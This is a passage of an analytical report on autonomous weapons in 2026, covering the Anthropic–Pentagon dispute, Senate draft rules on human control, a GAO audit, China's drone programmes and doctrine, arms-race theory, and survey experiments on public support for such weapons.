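A supplier's refusal holds a government back only if nobody else will sell it something similar. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, the company's competitor OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon.

OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei, who was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract, dismissed it as "safety theater" in an internal memo published by the news site The Information. Whatever the safety layer contained, suppliers signing new contracts were supposed to accept any lawful use under Hegseth's January order.

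The suppliers faced a choice like that of the two states in the game described earlier. If every leading AI company had refused to supply autonomous weapons, the Pentagon would have had to negotiate or make do with weaker models. Once one company accepted, the others could lose business by refusing and still prevent nothing. Anthropic told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in its support, but as individuals.

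In June Trump made it riskier for any supplier to refuse. Memorandum 11 requires the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct that is inconsistent with policies" in the memorandum. One of those policies is that contracts must ensure no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in its client note *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), interprets the termination rule as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

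That last policy has a good military reason, since no army wants a supplier able to switch off its equipment during a battle. It is less clear whether the policy also rules out a limit written only into a contract. Anthropic could not switch off an installed model, but a company that can sue over a forbidden use has some power to prevent it. A cautious supplier would probably drop the limit rather than wait to find out how the Pentagon reads the clause.

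### The Senate's draft law

Unlike a supplier, Congress can bind the Pentagon whichever company it buys from. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence authorisation act. The language came largely from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

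The draft would write the directive's review process into law, so that a defense secretary could no longer remove it by reissuing a document. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer conclude that this would effectively override Trump's order to update the directive, at least if the update removed people from decisions to strike. The draft also keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and spells out what weapons must have:

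- supervision by human operators, who receive enough data to monitor the weapon
- a method for intervening or ending the attack, and a fail-safe that allows manual control
- records of the data and logic the weapon used to select its targets

Taken literally, the second requirement would be a large change, because American policy can now accept weapons that humans control only before launch. The draft would exclude drones that fly without a radio link, like Russia's V2U, and bring the United States close to the Red Cross position. The Pentagon could argue that a timer or an automatic abort counts as a method of ending the attack, as in the 1907 rule on drifting mines. Such drones would also have difficulty meeting the record-keeping rule, because a drone that explodes on its target destroys any records it has not already transmitted.

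The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation would be legally required to make sure that the weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. But the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which could leave too few people to do the testing.

The committee also wants a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could help because one unit's near miss may be the only warning another unit gets of a rare error like the Patriot's.

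The draft prohibits using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This would write part of an existing US commitment into law. It would not prohibit the use of AI to help choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban in a separate bill.

These limits come with a request that the Pentagon "maximize uses" of the same technologies. The two are consistent if senators think that weapons under firm control are worth having in large numbers. Senators on the appropriations committee have proposed an extra $3 billion for the Pentagon's group that develops and buys autonomous drones, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Congress as a whole is trying to speed up autonomous weapons while keeping rules on them, and is not obviously trying to slow the race.

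### Where the bill stands

The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9. Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot who had written some of the language on human responsibility, voted against it because of its cost and the war with Iran. On 14 July, other Democrats voted against starting debate on the bill in the full Senate, and the motion failed with 50 votes to 46, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports. Democrats had written most of the bill's rules on human control, but they blocked it for reasons that had little to do with autonomous weapons.

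The House of Representatives narrowly passed its own version on 22 July. Like the Senate's plan, it includes a programme for reporting AI incidents, so that part is the most likely to survive.

In early December the bill was not yet law. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the procedure for a package that would fund the government beyond 11 December and might include the defence bill (Richman, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, 2026). Negotiators were still working on the text, and it is uncertain whether the rules on autonomous weapons will be in it. If the bill fails, Democrats could try to pass the rules in the next Congress, though Trump could veto them. Democrats will control both chambers and have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*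 (2026).

A lack of money may slow the Pentagon before any rule does. The administration asked for $53.6 billion to expand drone production in a separate package that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Defense Daily reports that the package appears to have reached a dead end. Congress could therefore delay thousands of drones without deciding who controls them.

### The auditors' report

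On 14 October 2026 the GAO published a review of how the Pentagon builds AI into weapons and other military tools. It surveyed ten officials, each about one project. Some of the projects identify targets automatically, while others process surveillance data or help commanders make decisions.

The auditors compared the projects with six "responsible AI" tenets from a 2021 Pentagon memorandum, which call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. According to KJZZ, the officials answered as follows:

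| Answer | Officials out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets | 4 |
| They did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment | 3 |

The first figure is probably the least worrying, although it sounds the worst, because a careful team looks for risks and finds some. The other two are more serious. Engineers build to the requirements, so a tenet missing from them may never reach the design. Without monitoring, it may go unnoticed when a system meets conditions it was not tested for.

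The auditors examined only ten of more than 300 projects, so their findings cannot establish how common these problems are. Even if they had picked the ten at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. Some projects were also at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets.

The staffing figures do not depend on a sample. In 2023 the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which helps teach project teams about the tenets, received permission to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had filled three of the posts, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest. Officials had told the auditors that more access to people who know the guidelines would help. Hiring seven more people would cost the Pentagon almost nothing, so low priority seems to explain the vacancies better than the arms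 race does. In his January speech Hegseth complained of "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years".

The tenets are weak. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that they come from a memorandum, not a formal instruction. The GAO can only recommend changes. It asked the Pentagon to clarify the duties of its AI oversight office and deal with the staff shortage, and the Pentagon agreed. Neither change had happened by 22 October, but eight days is too short to judge.

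### What the Pentagon did differently

The lawsuits produced the clearest change. Hegseth had announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers in the California case said contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon and, under a general licence, to write software for military systems. Lin then ruled the wider boycott unlawful. The September decision allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its own systems and keep contractors from using it in their work for the department, which is much less than Hegseth first ordered.

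The Pentagon did not change its position on the main issue. A week after Lin's ruling, Michael said that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The courts limited how harshly the government could punish a supplier for setting conditions, but they did not require the government to accept those conditions.

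Anthropic's refusal had some effect while the Pentagon needed its models. The two limits applied for about a year, and Michael was still negotiating on the day the formal notices arrived. In April, according to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Anthropic kept Claude out of autonomous weapons, but no evidence has emerged that its refusal stopped or delayed any such weapon. The Pentagon turned to other suppliers, and Trump ordered agencies to drop companies that behave as Anthropic had.

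The Senate's draft and the audit have not yet changed what the Pentagon does. Of the three forms of resistance, only the draft could restore human control that officials had decided to give up. It depends on a bill, and the budget and the war with Iran will determine whether that bill passes.

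## China: what it has fielded and what its rivals assume

According to Trump's Memorandum 11, America's competitors deploy autonomous technologies with little regard for human oversight. Russia's V2U drone fits that description, but Replicator was meant to match China. If China has already given up human control, the United States has to decide whether to follow. Otherwise, the United States may start an arms race in the mistaken belief that China has already begun one.

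### What China has shown

China has probably owned autonomous weapons since the 1990s, when Israel sold it the radar-hunting Harpy. American rules also permit such weapons after a senior review, so owning them does not set China apart. It is harder to tell whether China's newer weapons choose targets with less human involvement than American ones.

The table draws on *China trains AI-controlled weapons with learning from hawks, coyotes* (Hindustan Times, carrying a Wall Street Journal report), *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Global Times), *China shows apparently full-sized FH-97A drone in Zhuhai* (UA.News, 2026) and *Zhuhai Airshow 2026* (Aaj Tak, 2026).

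| System | What it is | What is public by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm 1 | Truck that launches up to 48 small fixed-wing drones | State television footage, 2024 |
| Atlas | Swarm launcher with a command vehicle and a support vehicle | Full demonstration on state television, March 2026 |
| Jiutian | Large drone that releases smaller ones | First flight, December 2025 |
| FH-97A | Jet drone for air combat and ground attack | Apparently full-size aircraft with air force markings, not confirmed in service |
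| Flying Blade | Uncrewed warship, 57 metres long | Due at the Zhuhai airshow, combat ability untested |
| "Robot wolves" | Armed four-legged robots | Military parade, September 2025 |

Most of these are displays. The analyst Collin Koh told Reuters, in a report carried by HotNews.ro's *China se pregătește să își etaleze roboții-soldați*, that the Zhuhai airshow, which opens on 7 December, has a strong element of strategic signalling. Even CETC, a state-owned electronics company that works on swarms, warned in September that "looking impressive is not the same as being combat-effective". It says that the coordination of identical drones is mature and that swarms can screen targets autonomously, but that they still struggle to recognise small targets in cluttered surroundings and to work together across air, land and sea.

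### Who decides to fire

None of the displays shows whether a person would approve each strike. In January 2026 Chinese state television reported that one operator could control more than 200 drones (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, RAND, 2026). If each drone had its own target and each approval took ten seconds, approving 200 strikes would take about 33 minutes. To strike faster, the operator would have to approve strikes in groups or let the software choose the targets. But the programme's example was reconnaissance, which doesn't require approving strikes.

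China also faces pressure to make uncrewed weapons less dependent on their link to human operators. A state-owned company is bringing an upgraded version of Hongshan, its software for commanding mixed groups of uncrewed vehicles, to Airshow China 2026 in Zhuhai, where operators will send commands to a base 2,600 kilometres away. The software also drafts strike plans. In Global Times' *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* (2026), the Chinese military commentator Song Zhongping said that the remote machines must make decisions autonomously to make up for satellite delays, but he did not say whether those decisions include firing.

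Procurement documents are more explicit about what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The projects they found in such documents include drone swarms that can identify, track and attack targets independently, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. A request shows that the PLA wants a weapon, but not that a company has delivered it or that commanders would use it without supervision. Wang and colleagues read more than 100 Chinese articles from January 2024 to July 2025 and found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up combat decisions or coordinate swarms, with no evidence of concrete use.

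### "Overtaking on the curve"

Chinese doctrine divides military modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanisation supplies modern weapons, informatisation connects them and collects their data, and "intelligentization" uses AI to process that data, speed up decisions and automate weapons. Xi Jinping, China's leader, wants a world-class military by the middle of the century.

In January 2025 two officers from an air defence brigade described how this might work. Commanders would issue a list of targets in real time instead of deciding in advance which unit strikes which target. Software would then compare the available weapons, assign the strikes and complete the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to hitting it. Each weapon could remain semi-autonomous if people still write the list, but if sensors and software generate it, nobody selects a target at any point, even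 though no single weapon does anything unusual.

China thinks it is behind its rivals and hopes intelligentization will change that. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi called it a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors "on the curve", according to Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. The phrase refers to a bend in the road, where a trailing car has a chance to pass. China cannot quickly match America's decades of experience with submarines, aircraft carriers and war, but a new kind of warfare might make that experience count for less.

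Most of the Chinese defence experts Bresnick read thought the United States was ahead in military AI. One group at Tsinghua University described Chinese military intelligence technology as "still in its infancy". Bresnick said in a Lawfare podcast that Americans fear China is catching up, while the Chinese fear the gap may be widening.

Both fears can be reasonable, because the two countries are behind in different things. Chinese factories can make a million or more cheap drones a year, while American production is in the tens of thousands. China worries about its sensors, its training data and its soldiers, who have not fought a war since 1979. So each government can feel justified in catching up where it is behind, even if neither country is weaker overall.

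China's leaders also doubt their own officers. The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Bresnick and his co-authors think the leadership may use AI to compensate. If so, China could give up human control of weapons because its leaders distrust their officers, regardless of what the United States does.

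### Evidence of caution

PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, maintains that human commanders have the final authority over AI. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, found 45 articles asserting this in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Their usual reason is that only a person can bear responsibility for war. When PLA Daily discusses autonomy, it describes commanders who delegate limited tasks and can still intervene, which would allow operator-supervised weapons.

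The increase is less striking than it looks because the number of articles mentioning AI also rose, from 967 to 2,513. The share that insisted on the commander's authority rose only from about 5 to 6 percent. As Lim notes, an official newspaper is evidence of the position the institution has authorised, not of what officers believe. It is even weaker evidence of how drones are configured.

Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. The experts who wrote them doubted that AI could tell combatants from civilians, and feared that it might hit friendly forces, start or escalate a war, or escape control. Most still wanted China to develop AI weapons.

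Wang and colleagues found little discussion of escalation or loss of control in articles from 2024 and 2025. The worry may have faded as the technology improved, but the two samples also differ. Only 20 of Bresnick's 59 articles came from authors identified as PLA affiliates, while Wang and colleagues focused on PLA publications and technical journals. Wang and colleagues add that officers may discuss such risks in internal journals, or leave that discussion to civilians.

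The Communist Party's insistence on control has an uncertain effect. In November 2026, PLA Daily writers complained that drone warfare was too fast for China's chain of command and pointed to Delta, Ukraine's battlefield data system (DroneXL, *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First*, 2026). American analysts doubt that the party will let front-line officers decide for themselves. *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future…* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues, 2026) finds a "fundamental tension" in Chinese military writing over whether to adopt mission command, in which commanders set an aim and subordinates choose how to achieve it.

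A party that does not trust a lieutenant to choose a target may not trust a drone to do so either. The Soviet leadership, which also valued central control, rejected the automatic nuclear trigger. But software follows its settings and has no political ambitions, so a party forced to choose might prefer the drone to the lieutenant. A mistake by a drone would also do China far less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch.

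American suspicion has better support on control in advance. Bresnick's experts criticised the PLA's standards and testing, and some said its training exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. Lim adds that Xi's purges have made honesty dangerous. By January 2026, five of the six officers Xi had appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 were gone, and new disciplinary rules warned against "fabricated training results". Lim mainly worries that false reports will corrupt the data AI learns from, though he thinks targeting software is less exposed because it relies on sensors. Officers' fear of reporting failure would also make their tests of any weapon less reliable.

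### China's definition of an unacceptable weapon

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), submitted to the United Nations talks, proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones. To clearly belong in the banned category, a weapon must have five characteristics at once. The table applies them to two weapons described earlier. China would probably call a mine automatic rather than autonomous, but the comparison shows how hard the criteria are to meet.

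| Characteristic | Contact mine | Russia's V2U drone, as Ukraine describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Enough explosive to kill | Yes | Yes |
| No human intervention during the whole task | Yes | Yes |
| No way to stop it once started | Yes | Yes |
| Kills regardless of conditions and targets | Yes | Apparently not, since it searches for targets |
| Learns and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No | No evidence |

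Neither has all five. The requirement that a weapon kill regardless of target adds little, because the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks. The requirement that it develop in unexpected ways also adds little, because few commanders would want such a weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), by Gerald Mako, argues that this threshold leaves out many of the systems China is developing, including some that might fail to distinguish civilians from soldiers. China kept the threshold unchanged through the 2025 talks.

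Chinese delegates dispute that the definition is narrow. In interviews quoted in a forum post, *China's position on autonomous weapons*, they said that weapons without any human oversight could soon exist, especially in technologically advanced countries like the United States. American officials make similar claims about their competitors.

China sets a strict standard for acceptable weapons, which humans must be able to suspend "at any time". A drone without a radio link would fail that test, whereas American policy can allow one that people control only before launch. The V2U, as Ukraine describes it, falls between China's two categories. It lacks some of the five characteristics of a banned weapon, but it isn't acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it after launch. China also wants each country to choose its own measures for acceptable weapons, so nobody else would enforce the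 standard.

Chinese industry may be moving towards one of the five characteristics. CETC lists "autonomous learning and evolution" among the core abilities of a good swarm and describes fully autonomous evolution during operations as a next frontier. Such a swarm would not meet the definition unless it exceeded human expectations, but the company's goal is close to what its government proposes to ban.

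### Where the evidence runs out

Outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has built AI into its current forces, according to NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*. China has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09 saying who must approve an autonomous weapon, and Mako notes that China reveals very little about its legal reviews. The best evidence about Russian drones came from wrecks in Ukraine, but China is not fighting a war, so analysts have no such wrecks to examine.

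Public evidence indicates that China wants weapons that select their own targets and is building the vehicles and software they would need. It does not establish that China has authorised its forces to use the new systems without a human decision on each strike, or that China is less willing to keep requiring one than the United States, which is also preparing for swarms.

### Is there an arms race at all?

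Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argued that the usual talk of an AI arms race was wrong. He used political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, in which two comparable rivals each raise military spending abnormally fast because of the other. Normal growth is 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 percent and may reach 25. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget.

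The situation has changed since then, more in the United States than in China. China's government announced defence budget increases of 7.2 percent for 2025 and 7.0 percent for 2026. Chinese prices are nearly flat, so real growth is close to these figures, which are above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold. The official budget leaves out some military spending, so actual growth could differ.

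Planned American spending on national defence rose from about $890 billion in fiscal year 2025 to about $1 trillion in 2026, including money from a one-off spending package. The increase is roughly 13 percent, or 10 percent after inflation, which is right at the threshold. For 2027 the administration asked for about $1.5 trillion, partly through the package that appears to have no way forward in Congress.

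Spending on autonomy has grown much faster. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, and its 2027 request included $53.6 billion for drone production alone. The 2020 estimate used a different definition, but that cannot explain most of a tenfold increase. China publishes no comparable figure.

There is still no arms race by Wallace's test, since only one side is near the threshold and much of its spending increase pays for ships, missiles and other things unrelated to autonomy. But the test is a poor way to tell whether states are giving up human control. Dreadnoughts were expensive, so a naval race showed up in budgets. Changing a drone's settings so that it no longer waits for approval costs almost nothing, so two states could both do it without a noticeable rise in spending.

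Scharre also warned that states that believe they are in a race may cut testing and field unsafe weapons, whatever their budgets and whether or not the race is real. His example of hurried testing is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure to keep to its schedule, the programme flew only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people.

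Militaries cut tests under ordinary deadlines too, as the Osprey shows, since no rival was racing to build one. Fear of China would add to that pressure. Recent American policy fits his warning, including Hegseth's view that moving too slowly is the greater risk and the proposal to cut the operational testing office by two-thirds. This does not prove the warning right, because a government may also cut testing to save money or because it dislikes bureaucracy.

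### The missile gap

The United States has misjudged a secretive rival before. In 1958, a year after the first satellite launch, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing this "missile gap". In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians have since put the number ready at about four, at a time when the United States already had several dozen.

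The 1958 estimate was therefore at least 20 times too high. In the Dutch simulation, a state can misjudge its rival's fleet by at most 25 percent. The estimate described what Soviet industry could build, but politicians treated it as a forecast of what it would build. It is easy to make the same mistake about China's drone factories. Being able to make a million drones doesn't mean China has decided to let them choose targets.

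Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories turned out missiles like sausages. The boast made the Soviet Union look stronger than it was, which made the United States more determined. Chinese displays of robot wolves and swarms could have the same effect on American planners.

Kennedy's government went on to field 1,000 Minuteman missiles even after it learned that the Soviet Union was not ahead. The Soviet Union, which was now behind, built up its own force during the 1960s. The mistaken American belief in a Soviet lead had helped to cause an arms race.

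### Is it safe to wait for proof?

Defenders of the American position can reply that a secretive rival will never supply proof. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter hidden until after the Cold War. It also secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, although the United States had given up its own. Satellite photographs, which were enough to count missile launchers in 1961, cannot show what a drone's software does. If the first clear evidence about China came from wrecks in the Taiwan Strait, it would come too late for a military that needs years to collect data, train operators and test its weapons.

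This is a good argument for preparing, but it doesn't show that the United States should assume the worst. In the small game, two equal states with a *c* of 1.5 should keep human control unless each thinks the other is more likely than not to drop it. The evidence on China doesn't justify treating that chance as zero, as waiting for proof in effect does, or as a certainty, as Memorandum 11 does.

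The game also leaves out an option that real governments have, which is to develop and test an autonomous mode but keep it switched off. In 1958, a state that waited for proof risked falling years behind, because missiles took years to build. If the weapons already exist and have passed their tests, dropping human control could take days, and the Pentagon already has a waiver for urgent needs. Waiting is therefore less risky than it was with missiles, provided the testing is done in advance.

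China would have trouble telling such preparation from actual use of the autonomous mode, and Chinese planners who fear they are falling behind could assume that the mode is already on.

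## Survey experiments: do people accept less control when a rival does?

A government that gives up human control of weapons has to answer to voters and needs officers willing to use the weapons. American officials often defend autonomous weapons by pointing to what rivals are doing. Since 2016, researchers have measured how much such arguments change people's minds.

### Horowitz's experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to groups, give each group a slightly different text and ask them all the same question. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the differences in the text caused it. Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the 2023 update of the Pentagon's directive, used this method for a 2016 article, "Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate". His respondents were a convenience sample, people who were easy to recruit rather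 than a cross-section of Americans.

In the group that answered without any context, 48 percent opposed autonomous weapons, 38 percent supported them and 15 percent were unsure, according to *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), a critique by the political scientist Charli Carpenter on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. Other groups read that the weapons would protect American troops, or were told whether they worked better than other weapons. In a reply to Carpenter, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), Horowitz explained that support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary.

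Support also rose when people heard that other countries were developing the weapons. In a lecture covered in *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* (The Colgate Maroon-News), Horowitz said that people's moral qualms went away "all of a sudden" when they were told American adversaries already had the technology.

### How large the effect is

A later poll suggests that many people keep their qualms about autonomous weapons even if a rival develops them first. In spring 2025, Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with American competitiveness in AI. It asked whether the United States should develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons, and whether it should if other countries developed them first. The figures come from Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* and Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons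 — until China builds them* (2025). The "no opinion" row is the remaining share of respondents.

| | No rival mentioned | Other countries develop them first | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 39% | 53% | +14 |
| of which strongly | 12% | 25% | +13 |
| Oppose | 48% | 32% | −16 |
| No opinion | 13% | 15% | +2 |

American support for the weapons rose from 39 to 53 percent when a rival had them, an increase of more than a third. At least one opponent in three stopped opposing them, but two thirds did not change their position, and 39 of every 53 supporters would have supported the weapons anyway. Nearly all of the net increase was in strong support, so the rival's weapons probably also strengthened the views of people who already mildly approved.

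Gallup seems to have put both questions to the same people, so they could see what had changed and may have felt that a different answer was expected. *AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025) provides better evidence that the rival causes the shift. In its experiment, run within a survey of 2,500 Americans, telling people that rivals were already developing lethal autonomous weapons increased support for these weapons.

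Telling people that allies were developing autonomous weapons increased support too. An ally's weapons pose little threat, so fear of falling behind an enemy cannot be the whole explanation. People may also take another country's decision as a sign that the weapons are useful or acceptable.

Competition from other countries did not change support for international limits on AI in war. Those limits are popular. In a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 74 percent wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning weapons that use AI to fire on targets autonomously. If 74 percent want a ban and 53 percent would build the weapons after a rival did, at least 27 percent of Americans hold both views. The two views are consistent. In the small game, a state with a *c* below 2 drops control once its rival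 has, although it would be better off if neither did.

### Polls that mention no rival

In late 2018 Ipsos polled 18,795 adults in 26 countries for Human Rights Watch, on behalf of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The poll described weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and asked how people felt about their use in war. *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019) reports that 61 percent were opposed, 22 percent in favour and 17 percent unsure. In the United States 52 percent were opposed and 24 percent in favour. Two years later an average of 61 percent across 28 countries were again opposed, according to Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021).

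Living next to an enemy does not explain the differences between countries. Support was highest in India (50 percent) and Israel (41 percent), which both have hostile neighbours. South Korea also has a hostile neighbour, but only 15 percent there were in favour.

These results differ from Gallup's partly because the pollsters asked different questions. Ipsos asked about using the weapons and Gallup about developing them, which commits a country to less. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a poll of 1,976 American adults that offered both options. In it, 49 percent wanted to research AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, and only 21 percent wanted to deploy them. The most popular policy is therefore close to keeping a tested autonomous mode switched off. Stronger wording also produces stronger opposition. In ARI's *National Tracking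 Poll* (2026), conducted for an advocacy group, 57 percent of Americans said AI weapons should never be allowed to decide by themselves to take a human life, and 29 percent disagreed.

The other reason is context. Horowitz argues that most people know little about autonomous weapons and may have no settled opinion. Adding context to a survey question shows how an argument could change the first reaction they would give without it.

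Carpenter objected that Horowitz had given people reasons to approve of the weapons but none to disapprove, such as civilian deaths or machines running out of control. She wanted to know what the public finds morally acceptable, because the law of war refers to the "public conscience" and campaigners cite polls in treaty talks. To find that out, she wrote in Duck of Minerva, researchers should ask neutral questions and let people explain their answers. Horowitz replied that some of his respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than other weapons. He had left out a condition in which they were worse because her survey had already found that most people were opposed.

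Carpenter's method is better for finding out what people think before anyone has tried to persuade them. Horowitz's is closer to what people would hear in an arms race, when a government will certainly mention the rival. But the government's opponents will mention accidents, and neither study measured what people think after hearing both arguments.

### Accuracy

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, did vary the danger to civilians. In June 2022 they asked 999 Americans to imagine a United Nations force about to strike a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village, and to say whether the commander should send a drone whose pilot picks the target or one whose software does. Without further information, only 7 percent chose the autonomous drone.

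Other groups read that data from earlier operations showed how often each drone mistook civilians for insurgents. The results, reported as odds ratios, convert to roughly these shares:

| What people read about mistakes | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Both drones make them equally often | about 13% |
| The piloted drone makes them slightly more often | about 60% |
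| The piloted drone makes them much more often | about 65% |

When the drones were equally accurate, the great majority still wanted a human to choose the target. That preference did not hold when the autonomous drone was slightly more accurate, and a larger advantage made little further difference. A separate group of 300 people had guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify targets about 55 percent of the time and the piloted one 37 percent, so much of the opposition may rest on a belief that autonomous drones make more errors. Telling people that officers would answer for unlawful deaths made no significant difference.

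The jump of nearly 50 points is larger than Gallup's 14, but the two are not directly comparable because choosing between two drones for a strike that will happen anyway is easier than deciding whether a country should have such weapons.

The respondents also received the accuracy figures as facts. A real government that had cut its tests short could still claim that its weapons spare civilians, and voters would have no way to check.

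A follow-up experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, found that people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China responded to accuracy in similar ways, though support was highest in China. The experiment also varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, which made no significant difference. It did not vary whether the enemy had autonomous weapons, so it does not contradict the American findings about rivals, but it suggests that an aggressive opponent is not enough by itself to make people accept less control.

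### Nine countries in 2026

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) compares attitudes to autonomous weapons with attitudes to other military uses of AI. In January 2026 Ipsos asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries how appropriate they found six uses, on a scale from 1 to 7. The countries were China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

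| Role of the AI | Not lethal | Lethal |
|---|---|---|
| Supports decisions | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies possible targets for future air strikes |
| Proposes, and a human decides | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Suggests attack options during combat |
| Acts alone | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

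People in all nine countries preferred the non-lethal uses. Among the lethal uses, support fell as the AI took over more of the decision, and it fell most at the last step, to a system that destroys enemy units by itself. That system had the least support in every country.

Even so, its average score was below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, but the midpoint of a 1-to-7 scale is 4.) Acceptance appears far higher than Ipsos found in 2018, though the questions differ. The 2026 question described a defence system that attacks "enemy units", and it appeared alongside five less troubling uses of AI. An attack drone that hunts for individual soldiers might well have scored lower.

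Only about 5 percent of the variation in support for military AI was between countries, so two people from the same country typically disagreed almost as much as two people from different countries. Chinese and Taiwanese respondents were more favourable overall and distinguished less between lethal and non-lethal uses, while Europeans distinguished most. The Chinese results are less certain, since people there may hesitate to criticise the military in a survey.

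Jungherr and colleagues also found that the best predictor of support for military AI was whether people think AI benefits society. Other things being equal, support was about 2.7 points higher among people who agreed most strongly than among those who disagreed most strongly. Distrust of Russia went with more support in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, but the difference between the two ends of the trust scale was only about 0.3 points. Trust in China made no clear difference in any country, including Taiwan and the United States.

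This is weak support for the idea that fear of a rival drives opinion. Distrusting a government is different from believing that it has fielded autonomous weapons, and the survey did not ask about the latter. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more favourable to its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may want their own country to have a dangerous technology because others will, but say their data cannot test this.

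### Officers

Carpenter (2013), in *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons*, found that American military personnel, veterans and their families opposed these weapons more strongly than the general public did. Active-duty troops were the most opposed.

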